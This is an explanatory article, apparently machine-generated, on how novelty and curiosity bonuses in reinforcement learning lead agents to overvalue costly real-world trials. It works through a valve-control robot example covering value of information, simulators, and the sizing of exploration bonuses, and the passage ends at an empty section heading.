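# How curiosity and novelty rewards lead AI agents to overvalue real-world trials

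## Exploration, intrinsic rewards and simulators

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. An exploration bonus is extra reward that designers give the program for trying unfamiliar things. For example, a robot that runs a cooling system might have to choose how far to open a valve. It has always kept the valve between 20 and 40 percent open. Opening it to 70 percent might cool the plant with less pumping, or it might be useless. The robot can try 70 percent on the real valve and record what happens, or it can test the setting in a simulator, a program that predicts how the machine would respond. The simulation takes a few seconds of computing, while a trial on the real machine takes time, causes wear and might burst a seal.

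Now suppose the robot earns a reward for novelty, measured by how rarely it has met a state or something like it, and its software counts only visits on the real machine. After ten thousand simulated runs at 70 percent, that count is still zero, so the robot would earn the full novelty reward on the real valve even if the simulator had already shown it everything it needed to know. A *real trial* is an action taken in the real world at least partly to learn from its outcome. A novelty reward can make the agent rate a real trial as more informative than it is if the reward ignores what the agent could learn without the trial, from a simulator, from recorded data or by asking a person.

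### The basic vocabulary

The learner is the *agent*. At each step the world is in some *state*, the agent picks an *action*, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. For the robot, the state might consist of temperatures, pressures and the current valve opening. An action is a new opening, and the reward could be the cooling delivered minus the electricity the pump used. A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. The agent's goal is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted.

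An agent that only exploits what it already knows can keep choosing a worse action. Say that opening the valve to 40 percent earns 5 units an hour and the agent's initial estimate for 70 percent is 4. If the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, it never tries 70 percent, so it never corrects that estimate, even if the true figure is 8. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off, in which an agent that sees little of its environment decides badly, but spending steps on unfamiliar parts means giving up immediate reward.

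The simplest way to explore is to act at random now and then. This works if a few random steps can reach the reward, but fails if reaching it takes a long sequence of steps. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) point out in *VIME* that on one standard test problem, a chain of states, the training time needed by a common random rule grows exponentially with the number of states. An agent acting at random can also repeat unsafe actions, which Amin and colleagues consider a particular worry in robotics.

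### Paying the agent to explore

The other remedy is to change the reward. The agent learns from

r = e + b

where e is the task reward and b is the bonus. The bonus is an *intrinsic reward*: the agent's own learning system generates it, for novelty, surprise or learning, whether or not the task is going well. The learning algorithm then maximizes r exactly as it would have maximized e. It has no separate account for the two terms, so a unit of bonus is worth as much to the agent as a unit of cooling. Designers therefore usually multiply b by a scaling factor, and the version in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows that factor to shrink over time. Four families of bonus recur in the research.

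The simplest uses counts. If the agent has visited a state n times, or tried an action n times in that state, the bonus is

b = β/√n  or  b = β/n

where the constant β sets the size. The motive is statistical: the likely error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the bonus tracks how wrong the agent's estimates may still be. With β at 1, the hundredth visit pays 0.1 under the first formula and 0.01 under the second.

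Plain counting fails for an agent with a camera because the agent hardly ever receives the same image twice. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) addresses this with a *pseudo-count*. The agent keeps a density model, which assigns a probability to each screen image. If an image has probability ρ before the agent sees it once more and ρ′ afterwards, its pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). For example, if the probability rises from 2 percent to about 2.97 percent, the pseudo-count is 2, as if the agent had already seen the image twice. A smaller rise from the same starting probability would give a higher count. Because the model generalizes, an image the agent has never seen can still have a positive count if it resembles familiar ones.

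A second family pays for *surprise*, meaning how badly the agent predicted what it then observed. The agent trains a model that predicts the next state from the present state and the action, and the bonus is the squared error:

b = (η/2) ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

with η as the scale. The idea is that predictions are worst where the agent has had the least practice. The features are a compressed description of the state. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, obtained them by training another network to guess which action led from one state to the next. That network has no reason to encode things the agent cannot influence, such as leaves moving in a breeze. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) the bonus takes a more general form, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to what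 actually happened. Squared error is the special case in which the model's predictions follow a bell curve of fixed width.

*Random network distillation* keeps the prediction error and changes what the agent has to predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, defined the bonus as

b = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where x is the new observation, f is a fixed network with random weights and f̂ is a network that learns to imitate it. The algorithm runs as follows:

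1. Create the target network f with random weights and never change it. It turns every observation into a list of numbers with no particular meaning.
2. Create the predictor network f̂.
3. Let the agent act. For each new observation, compute the squared difference between the two outputs, and divide by a running estimate of the spread of past intrinsic returns so that the scale stays steady.
4. Train the predictor on the observations that the agent has gathered. Its error falls on familiar kinds of observation and stays high on others.
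5. Update the policy using both e and b, and go back to step 3.

The predictor is trained to match f because f always gives the same output for the same observation, so randomness in the world does not make that output unpredictable. To test whether the error measures novelty, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, a mixture of zeros and one other digit. The more examples of the other digit the mixture contained, the smaller the error on new images of that digit.

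The last family rewards *information gain*. Here the agent holds a probability distribution over possible models θ of how the world works, and the bonus measures how far a new observation shifts that distribution:

b = η D_KL[ p(θ | h, a, s′) ‖ p(θ | h) ]

In this formula, h is the agent's history so far, a is its action and s′ is the state that followed. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Averaged over the possible next states, it equals the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about the world's dynamics, measured in bits. The aim is to reward the agent for what it learns from an observation, however odd or ordinary the observation looks. For large models nobody can compute the updated distribution exactly, so Houthooft and colleagues approximate it with a neural network that stores a mean and a spread for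 each of its weights.

None of these formulas includes the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the agent's decisions from having the evidence. An agent that maximizes these rewards may not even collect the most evidence. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct a small environment in which the best policies under particular count, prediction-error and information-gain rewards collect strictly less evidence than another available policy.

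### Why researchers adopted the bonuses

Novelty bonuses helped agents learn tasks with *sparse* rewards, which had held the field back. In these tasks, the agent gets no reward until it has done a long series of things right, so it has nothing to learn from. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps and can go hundreds of steps between rewards. Most agents before 2016 averaged close to zero points. With a pseudo-count bonus, Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned to pass through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames of play, and one run reached a steady 6,600 points.

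Two years later, random network distillation brought the average score to 8,152, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, with no access to the game's score, which still found more than half of the rooms. The gains were uneven across the six hard games in the study. The bonus raised the score from 0 to 1,859 on Venture and from 105 to 8,666 on Private Eye. It made little difference on Gravitar and Solaris, and neither agent earned any points on Pitfall!

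Other exploration bonuses also helped. Houthooft and colleagues tested three simulated control tasks that give a reward only at the goal, such as driving an underpowered car out of a valley. Agents relying on random noise almost never reached the goal, and agents given an information-gain bonus did far better. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on curiosity alone, and it crossed a good part of the first level of Super Mario Bros. The case for rewarding exploration is therefore strong, at least in games and simulated control.

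### What more data can and cannot remove

How much an agent can learn from a trial depends on the kind of uncertainty it has. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the usual definitions: *epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more information, while *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself and remains however much data the agent collects.

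A coin of unknown bias has both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a box holds two coins, one fair and one that lands heads nine times in ten. An agent draws one at random and must predict the next toss without knowing which coin it has. The chance of heads is 70 percent, which amounts to 0.88 bits of uncertainty. If the agent knew which coin it had, it would still face 0.73 bits on average, and that part is aleatoric. The other 0.15 bits are epistemic. After a few hundred tosses, the agent knows which coin it has and almost no epistemic uncertainty remains, but if the coin is fair, heads and tails are still equally likely on the next toss.

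The bonuses also differ in which of the two parts they reward. The expected information gain from the first toss equals the epistemic 0.15 bits, and it falls to zero as the agent learns. A surprise reward of −log₂ p gives 0.88 bits on average for the same toss, and it keeps giving one bit for every toss of a fair coin. Researchers call this flaw the noisy-TV problem.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves with a small construction that whether more data reduces uncertainty depends on where the data come from. At one location, every observation is a fair coin flip, whatever the value of a hidden bit. At a second location, the observation equals the bit. An agent that must predict the second location can gather data at the first forever and still have one full bit of uncertainty, while a single observation at the second removes it. Young therefore splits epistemic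 uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only a different source of data removes.

The valve can behave the same way. If a seal starts to leak only above 60 percent, years of readings at 40 percent may not reveal the problem. A simulator that models the seal correctly could reveal it. If the simulator leaves the seal out, more runs are like more flips at the first location, and only other evidence, such as a real trial or an engineer's knowledge of the seal, will help.

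### Simulators and recorded data

A simulator takes a state and an action and returns a prediction of the next state, and often of the reward. Engineers write some simulators from the equations of physics and train others on measurements. The difference between the prediction and what the real system does is the *simulator error*. An *offline dataset* is a fixed record of earlier states, actions and outcomes, such as years of logs from a plant run by human operators. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in its title for methods that learn from previously collected data without collecting more. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends these methods where exploration is expensive, slow, dangerous or ethically impossible, but warns that safety depends on how well the dataset covers the situations that matter.

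An ordinary bonus b doesn't reflect the logs or the simulated runs, because it is computed from the agent's own experience. The count n goes up when the agent visits a state, the predictor in random network distillation trains on observations the agent gathered, and h in the information-gain formula is the agent's own history. The logs and simulated runs affect b only if designers deliberately feed them into these quantities.

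The effect on the robot's incentives can be large. Bellemare and colleagues used the bonus β/√(n + 0.01), where n is the pseudo-count and the small constant avoids division by zero. The bonus is 10β at a count of zero and about β/100 at a count of ten thousand. If the robot's ten thousand simulated runs at 70 percent counted as visits, the bonus for trying that setting on the real valve would be a thousand times smaller. The ordinary formula gives those runs no weight, though whether they should count in full depends on the simulator error.

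This omission did no harm in the games. The Atari emulator was the agent's entire world, so the agent could not have learned the same thing elsewhere with fewer resources, and a fatal mistake only meant a restart. Burda and colleagues ran most of their experiments on 128 copies of a game in parallel, for a total of 1.97 billion frames. There is only one copy of a given cooling plant, and a bad valve setting there can lose a day's production.

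## What information from a trial is worth

Whether the robot should open the real valve to 70 percent depends on how it would use the result. If it would leave the valve at its present setting whatever the result, the trial would add wear and risk without improving its decision, however much it learned about seals and flow rates. An experiment can therefore have high *expected information gain*, which measures how much uncertainty it is expected to remove, but no *value of information*, which measures how much it is expected to improve decisions.

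### Bits and payoffs

The information measure comes from Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, who adapted it from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Let θ stand for whatever the agent doesn't know and y for the result of the trial. Then

EIG = E[ log₂ p(θ | y) − log₂ p(θ) ] = H(θ) − E[ H(θ | y) ]

where H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. Apart from scaling, this is the information-gain bonus averaged over the possible results. Lindley proposed the measure for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". It has since spread well beyond that purpose, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes it as widely adopted in modern experimental design.

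The value of information has a separate history, which *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces back to the statistician David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, set out the measure in 1966. If u(d, θ) is the payoff of decision d when the truth is θ, then

VOI = E[ max_d E[ u(d, θ) | y ] ] − max_d E[ u(d, θ) ]

The value of a trial is the expected task reward when the agent sees the result before choosing its best decision, minus the expected task reward when it chooses without seeing the result. This difference is in units of task reward, so a designer can subtract the cost of the trial from it directly. Information gain is measured in bits, so subtracting a cost such as pump wear requires an exchange rate, which the information-gain formula doesn't supply.

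In *Search as Computation Allocation*, Tuisov (2026) proves that information gain does equal the value of an observation in one case, when the agent's final task is to state a probability for each possibility and its penalty is −log of the probability it gave to the truth. The lowest expected penalty is then the entropy, so removing each bit of uncertainty lowers the expected penalty by one unit. A robot choosing a valve setting, however, loses nothing by being unsure as long as it picks the better setting.

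### Two valve settings

Suppose the robot must choose between two valve settings. Setting A yields 10 units for certain. Setting B yields 16 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, so its expected value is 6.4. Without further evidence, the robot should choose A.

A real trial would reveal B's payoff before the robot commits itself. The table multiplies each payoff by its probability.

| | B is good (0.4) | B is bad (0.6) | Total |
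|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Choose B | 6.4 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Choose after the trial | 6.4 | 6 | 12.4 |

Without the trial, the robot has to take one of the first two rows whole. With it, the robot can take the larger entry in each column, which gives 12.4. The trial is therefore worth 2.4. It also carries an expected loss of 2, from 1 unit of wear and a 1 percent chance of an accident that loses 100. The expected net gain is 0.4, so the robot should run the trial if it has no other source of evidence.

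The table also contains the proof of a general theorem: an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and maximizes expected payoff never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. This is because the sum of the largest entries in each column is always at least as large as the largest row total, whatever the table's size or numbers. The agent expects to gain unless the same decision would be best after every possible result. The statistician I. J. Good published this argument in 1967, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) goes through it step by step. Frank Ramsey had proved a version in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

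Blackwell's work from the early 1950s, including *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), ranks whole experiments. If one experiment ranks above another, a Bayesian agent does at least as well with it in every decision problem, as Whitmeyer explains in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023). Having no evidence ranks lowest. An experiment ranks above any signal that someone could produce by adding random errors to its results.

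Good also applied the theorem to evidence that an agent already has. Reading a record is itself an observation, so as long as it takes almost no time or effort, the agent should keep reading until it has used all the evidence in the record. The robot should therefore read the plant's logs before touching the valve.

### Where the theorem stops

Good required the cost to be negligible. A real trial on a cooling plant does not meet this condition, so the robot has to compare 2.4 with 2 instead of simply accepting the evidence.

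Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the proof also assumes the experiment does not change the thing under test. His example is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When it is time to use the match, Costello is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier to check. Similarly, if a trial bursts the seal, the robot learns about setting B but can no longer use it. Tuisov rules out such cases by restricting the theory to steps that affect only the final decision and the cost of reaching it.

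The theorem also assumes that the agent interprets its evidence correctly. Whitmeyer gives an example with two actions. One always pays 0, and the other is a gamble that pays 20 or −30 with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking only if the chance of the good outcome exceeds 60 percent. An encouraging signal raises that chance to 56 percent. An agent that overreacts and believes the chance is 62.5 percent will take the gamble, at an expected loss of about 1.9. It would have done better with no signal. For any agent that overreacts in this way, the harm from evidence can be arbitrarily large, depending on the decision problem.

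More evidence does not always correct a mistaken belief either. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) models a person who overrates their own ability. When results disappoint, this person blames outside conditions and adjusts their behavior to fit that explanation. The results then get worse, and the person blames the conditions more. An agent that trusts a wrong simulator runs the same risk.

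### What the trial adds after a simulation

Now suppose the robot has a simulator that correctly identifies whether B is good or bad 90 percent of the time, and running it reduces the payoff by 0.1. The simulator predicts "good" with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. After that prediction, the chance that B is good is 0.36/0.42, or 86 percent, and B's expected payoff is 13.71, so the robot should choose B. After a prediction of "bad", which has probability 0.58, the chance that B is good falls to 7 percent and the robot should choose A. Before subtracting the 0.1, the robot's expected payoff is 0.42 × 13.71 + 0.58 × 10 = 11.56.

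The trial would still raise the expected payoff to 12.4, but the increase is now only 0.84. If the simulator predicted "good", the trial is worth 1.43, because it protects the robot from a 14 percent chance of choosing a setting that pays nothing. If the simulator predicted "bad", the trial is worth 0.41, because there is a small chance it would show that B was good after all. Both values are less than the trial's cost of 2.

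| Plan | Expected payoff | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A at once | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Run the trial | 12.4 | 2 | 10.4 |
| Run the simulator | 11.56 | 0.1 | 11.46 |
| Run the simulator, then the trial | 12.4 | 2.1 | 10.3 |

In this example the simulator's prediction is a noisy copy of the trial's result, so by Blackwell's ranking the trial is the better experiment for every decision about B. The robot should still skip it, because the trial's value depends on how much it adds to evidence the robot can get anyway. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses the same approach to measure what one signal adds to another, comparing what a perfectly rational agent would earn with both signals and with only one.

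Write V(·) for the expected payoff of the best decision after some body of evidence, before costs. The *marginal value* of a trial is

V(cheaper evidence and trial) − V(cheaper evidence)

and *overvaluation* is the excess of the reward that the agent's learning system credits for the trial's information over that amount:

overvaluation = credited bonus − [ V(cheaper evidence and trial) − V(cheaper evidence) ]

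Suppose the designers add an exploration bonus of 3 units per bit of information gain and compute it without the simulator. Before any evidence, the robot's uncertainty about B is 0.97 bits, and the trial removes all of it, so the bonus is 2.91 units. This overvalues the trial by 2.91 − 0.84 = 2.07 units. The bonus exceeds the trial's cost of 2, so it is enough to make the robot run the trial even after running the simulator. The robot then loses an expected 1.16 units compared with stopping after the simulation.

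Overvaluation changes what the robot does only when the trial's cost lies between its marginal value and the bonus, here between 0.84 and 2.91. Without the simulator, the bonus would still have exceeded the trial's value by 0.51, but this would have done no harm because the trial would have been worth running anyway. The rate of 3 units per bit is about right for the simulator, which removes 0.51 bits and is worth 1.56. The trial then removes the remaining 0.46 bits, which are worth 1.83 each. The value of a bit depends on what the agent already knows, so a single rate cannot be right for both the simulator and the trial.

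An agent that could plan perfectly would need no curiosity or novelty bonus. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes the ideal policy, which weighs each action's immediate reward together with the later reward that its information makes possible. Computing that policy is infeasible for most problems, and a bonus is a rough substitute. An agent that plans ahead and also collects a bonus counts part of the information's value twice.

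The trial can still be worth running when a simulator is available. Suppose the simulator were right only 70 percent of the time. After a prediction of "good", B's expected payoff would be 9.74, still below A's 10, so on its own the simulator would never change the robot's choice and would be worth nothing. But the trial would be worth 3.65 after "good" and 1.33 after "bad". The robot's best plan would be to run the simulator and follow it with the trial only if the prediction is "good", for a net 10.66, which is more than it would get by going straight to the trial. In this example, the trial is no longer worth running after a "good" prediction once the simulator's accuracy passes about 86 percent.

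### Four separate errors

Several problems can lead an agent to run a real trial it should have skipped, and fixing one may not fix the others.

A surprise bonus may reward the agent for noise. Suppose the real machine displays a random three-digit number during each trial. A bonus of −log₂ p counts another 10 bits per trial for the digits, which at 3 units per bit gives the agent 30 units, about ten times what it gets for learning whether B works. The digits have no value because they are equally likely to come up whether B is good or bad. Measuring information gain about B would correctly give them zero.

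Viteri and colleagues prove that such a display can draw an agent away from real evidence. In their example, a machine has an alarm that will either ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At startup the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently turns off a display of random digits and colors. If it skips the inspection, the display keeps running. The agent already knows the display's exact probabilities. Every policy that maximizes the surprise reward still skips the inspection, no matter how much the agent discounts later rewards. The same is true for a count bonus summed over 64 steps or more.

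The agent may also receive reward for knowledge that changes no decision. If B's good payoff drops from 16 to 9 and nothing else changes, the trial still removes 0.97 bits of uncertainty and still earns 2.91, but the robot will choose A whatever the result, so the trial is worth nothing. The trial is worth 0.04 at a good payoff of 10.1 and 6 at a good payoff of 25, though it removes the same 0.97 bits in both cases. Tuisov proves more generally that choosing the observation with the most information gain can capture an arbitrarily small fraction of the best available value. The only guarantee is that when the possible losses are limited, an observation that carries very little information about what determines them cannot be worth much.

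Designers can avoid this error by computing the exploration term in units of reward from the start. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a 1999 rule that adds to each action's expected payoff the average gain from learning its true payoff. The gain is zero unless the knowledge would change which action looks best. For setting B, the term is 2.4 initially and 1.43 once the robot's probabilities include a simulated prediction of "good", matching the figures above. But the calculation goes only one step ahead. Valuing the 70 percent simulator the same way would give zero and miss its use in deciding whether to run the trial.

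In the main example, most of the overvaluation comes from rewarding the agent for information it could have got from the simulator. The simulator could have supplied 0.51 of the trial's 0.97 bits at a cost of 0.1. At a reward of 3 per bit, those 0.51 bits account for 1.54 of the 2.07 units of overvaluation. The other 0.54 remains even if the designers reward only the information the simulator can't supply, because 3 per bit is too high a reward for those remaining bits.

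Finally, the agent may leave out harm. Suppose it counts the 1 unit of wear but misses the 1 percent chance of losing 100. After the simulator predicts "good", a trial is worth 1.43. The agent subtracts only 1 of the 2 units of expected damage, so it runs the trial and loses 0.57 in expectation. This error is about damage, so it can occur even when overvaluation is zero. It is also hard to correct from experience, because an agent that has run 50 trials has a 61 percent chance of never having seen the accident.

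### Knowledge for tasks nobody has named yet

All of these figures depend on the designers knowing which decision the evidence will serve, and a defender of information gain can reply that they often don't. What the robot learned about the valve may matter for a task that nobody has planned yet. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, makes this argument about scientists, who typically have no clear idea of the utility of their results. The paper shows that maximizing expected information also maximizes expected utility, given a suitable set of decisions and a reasonable constraint on the utility function. For experiments on human subjects, *Active Inference with People* (2026) similarly treats information gain as suited to studies that aim at knowledge, and decision theory as suited to those that seek particular outcomes, such as clinical trials.

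The objection is right that later uses can justify a trial. Suppose several plants with the same valve will face the same choice, and one accurate answer would serve them all. After the simulation, the trial adds 0.84 per plant on average but costs 2 just once, so it is worth running for three or more plants. That minimum falls to two if the simulator predicted "good" and rises to five if it predicted "bad". A designer who considers only the present decision can therefore greatly undervalue a trial.

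But designers can include later uses in the calculation without measuring the trial's value in bits. For experimenters who do not know who will act on their data or by what rule, *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) assigns probabilities to the possible users and their rules, then judges each experiment by the experimenter's expected loss. The robot's designers could do the same with future tasks. If they see an even chance that one more plant will face the choice, the trial's marginal value rises from 0.84 to 1.26, which is still too little.

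When nobody can even roughly estimate the probabilities of future uses for the information, information gain is a reasonable way to rank trials with equal downsides, but the designers can't use it to decide whether to run any of them. Multiplying Bernardo's utility function by ten doesn't change the ranking of experiments, so the argument can't be used to determine whether a bit is worth 3 units of cooling or 0.3, and the decision to risk the plant depends on that number.

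The possibility of unknown future tasks also doesn't justify three of the four errors. An agent that knows the display's probabilities can generate equivalent digits itself, so by Blackwell's reasoning the real ones can't improve its decisions on any later task. A simulator that can supply a result today can usually supply it next year too, as long as someone keeps the simulator. And a burst seal does the same damage however many uses the knowledge has.

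## Exploration bonuses that exceed the value of information

Designers who add an exploration bonus have to choose its size. With too small a bonus, the robot may keep a poor valve setting permanently, and with too large a bonus, it will run real trials whose results don't justify running them. One standard for judging the size is the perfect planner described earlier, a *Bayes-optimal* agent that plans ahead over everything it might come to believe and needs no bonus.

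### An agent that needs no bonus

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for each hour the plant stays within its temperature range. The robot has learned from long experience that this happens in 55 percent of hours at the usual valve opening. It has never tried the valve at 70 percent open, and it assigns equal probability to every success rate from 0 to 100 percent at that setting. Its expected reward for the first hour there is therefore 0.5.

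With one hour left, the robot should use the usual opening. With two hours left, it should try the 70 percent opening first. If that succeeds, its estimate for the 70 percent opening would rise to two thirds and it would use that opening again, but if it fails, the estimate would fall to one third and it would return to the usual opening. The expected total is 0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55 = 1.108, slightly more than the 1.10 from two hours at the usual opening. With three hours left, the advantage of trying the 70 percent opening first grows from 0.008 to 0.075.

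Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, write the general rule for such planning as

V_H(b, s) = max_a { R(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | b, s, a) V_{H−1}(b′, s′) }

where R is the task reward, b is the agent's current belief about how the world works, H is the number of steps left (the *horizon*), and b′ is the belief the agent will hold after it sees the next state s′. All of the exploration comes from b′. If the agent plans with its present belief b on both sides, the 70 percent opening looks worth 0.5 an hour forever and the robot never tries it.

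### Why designers use optimism instead

The rule is rarely usable because the agent has to plan over its possible beliefs as well as the states of the world, and there are too many beliefs to compute. An agent with 10 states and 3 actions keeps 300 counts, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Each step can have up to 30 outcomes, so 20 steps can produce up to about 3.5 × 10²⁹ histories. An exact method exists for problems with only one state, like the valve example, but Kolter and Ng note that it does not extend to problems with several. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2018) adds that exact planning can be infeasible even for very small problems, and that direct approximations can fail badly.

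Most algorithms with proven guarantees rely on *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. The agent plans with its current beliefs, adds a bonus for whatever it has rarely tried, and acts as if the inflated values were true. Designers prefer estimates that are too high because the agent corrects them by trying the action, whereas an estimate that is too low can last forever because the agent avoids the action. But if only real visits reduce the bonus, every correction takes more real trials.

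### How fast the bonus should shrink

Kolter and Ng studied the bonus β/(1 + n), where n counts the agent's observations of an action in a state, plus any counts built into its prior belief. They prove that with β = 2H², where H is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, the agent's estimates never fall below the Bayes-optimal values. Roughly, one more observation can shift the agent's predicted probabilities by at most 2/(1 + n) in total. Over H steps, the agent can make at most H observations and, if each step's reward is at most 1, earn at most H. Learning can therefore add at most about 2H²/(1 + n), which is the size of the bonus.

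It usually covers far more than that. In the three-hour example, n starts at 2, because the robot's prior is equivalent to having seen one success and one failure. Any β between 0.15 and 0.25 makes a robot that plans with its present belief act exactly like the Bayes-optimal one, but the formula gives β = 18. With that bonus, the robot would choose the 70 percent opening in all three hours whatever happened, for an expected total of 1.5, compared with 1.65 if it never explored and 1.725 if it explored optimally.

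Kolter and Ng's first theorem concerns a much longer run. With β = 2H², the agent acts within ε of the Bayes-optimal policy, with probability at least 1 − δ, on all but a number of steps of order

(|S| |A| H⁶ / ε²) × log(|S| |A| / δ)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. This is polynomial, so it avoids the exponential growth of random exploration, but it can still be enormous. With 10 states, 3 actions, a horizon of 6 and ε at 0.1, the first factor alone is 140 million. At one step an hour, that is 16,000 years. The figure is an upper bound and no forecast, but it shows how little "polynomial time" promises to someone running a plant. In Kolter and Ng's own test, on a chain of five states with a horizon of 6, the best β was 2.5, while the theorem requires 72.

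An earlier algorithm by Strehl and Littman used β/√n, which shrinks far more slowly. Suppose the 70 percent opening is worse by 0.05 units an hour and the robot's estimates are already correct. The robot will still keep choosing that opening until the bonus falls to 0.05. If β is 1 and the count starts at zero, that takes 19 trials with β/(1 + n) and 400 with β/√n. Doubling β raises these numbers to 39 and 1,600.

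Kolter and Ng's second theorem shows the purpose of the slower bonus. An algorithm is *PAC-MDP* (short for "probably approximately correct" in a Markov decision process, the standard model of states, actions and rewards) if, in every environment, with high probability, it acts within ε of the best possible policy on all but a polynomial number of steps. Here "best" means best in the actual environment, whatever the agent's prior belief. Kolter and Ng prove that an algorithm is not PAC-MDP if its bonus has a fixed β and shrinks faster than 1/√n.

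The proof uses two actions. One gives a reward of 1 with probability ¾ and otherwise nothing, and the other gives a known reward slightly below 0.75. The error in an average of n rewards shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a bonus that shrinks faster eventually becomes smaller than the error. There is then at least a 15 percent chance that the random action's estimated reward plus its bonus falls below the known reward. If that happens, the agent switches to the known action and never returns, because it collects no more data that could correct the estimate.

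The loss in this construction is small, about 0.019 units a step, or 2.5 percent of the best payoff, for a bonus of β/n with β = 2.5. Kolter and Ng call the setting fairly extreme and saw little sign of the problem on the chain.

### Uncertainty that adds up along a chain

A bonus can be the right size for each step and still be too large for a plan of many steps. O'Donoghue and colleagues show this with a choice between two actions. The first gives a single random reward with variance σ² and ends the episode. The second leads through a chain of H states, each with an independent random reward of variance σ²/H. After the agent has tried each action n times, it is equally uncertain about the two total rewards, with variance σ²/n and standard deviation σ/√n for each.

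A typical bonus algorithm adds a bonus proportional to the standard deviation at every step. For the first action, this gives σ/√n. For the second, the agent collects H bonuses of σ/√(Hn), which sum to σ√(H/n), too large by a factor of √H. For example, with H = 10, σ = 1 and n = 100, both totals have a standard deviation of 0.1, but the bonuses are 0.1 and 0.32. The agent would have to try the chain 1,000 times to bring its bonus down to 0.1.

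The sum is too large because independent errors partly cancel. Adding standard deviations treats all ten estimates as if they were too low at once. (If one unknown, such as the wear of a shared pump, caused all ten errors, they would not cancel and the sum would be right.) Variances of independent errors do add, so O'Donoghue and colleagues pass variances back from step to step:

u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + expected u at the next step

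where ν is the uncertainty that arises at the present step and u bounds the variance of the whole future total. They call this the *uncertainty Bellman equation*. For the chain it gives ten terms of σ²/(10n), which sum to the correct σ²/n.

They then simulated this choice with H = 10, σ = 1 and average payoffs of 1 for the single reward and 0 for the chain. Over 500 random seeds, the agent with summed bonuses took much longer to discover that the first action was better, and it had much higher *regret*, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best policy. O'Donoghue and colleagues had tuned the scale of its bonus, so a badly chosen β alone does not explain the result. A smaller β shrinks both bonuses but leaves their ratio at √10. A robot that summed bonuses this way would favor an unfamiliar ten-stage start-up procedure over a single unfamiliar valve setting, even if it were equally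 uncertain about both.

### Over-exploration in tests

*Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (Kawaguchi, 2016) argues that PAC-MDP algorithms often explore so much that they earn little reward for a long time. Most earlier papers on these algorithms either reported no experiments or tuned the parameters to values where the theoretical guarantee no longer applied.

Kawaguchi ran several of these algorithms with the prescribed parameter values. On a five-state chain with a horizon of about 148 steps, Kolter and Ng's formula gives a β of about 43,800. Without a cap, the bonus would exceed the highest possible one-step reward for about the first 43,800 visits. Two PAC-MDP algorithms performed reasonably once Kawaguchi chose settings for which their guarantees no longer hold.

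The same thing happened on harder problems. In a test with an underpowered car in a valley, a PAC-MDP algorithm reached the goal several times and then kept exploring because it had not yet ruled out something better. In a simulation of HIV treatment, the agent decided each day for 1,000 days whether to give either of two types of drug. The algorithm did reasonably well with a permitted error ε at least as large as the highest total reward in the test, but an error that large makes its guarantee meaningless. With a real patient, each day of needless exploration would have been a day of treatment.

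Kawaguchi's alternative limits optimism to what the agent could learn from h more observations. After observing an action's outcome n times, the agent plans as if the next h tries will all have the best possible outcome. This optimism shrinks in proportion to h/n. In the car problem, h = 10 earned the most reward. Kawaguchi acknowledges that some environments would need a much larger h, which brings back the long exploration.

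### The case for a larger bonus

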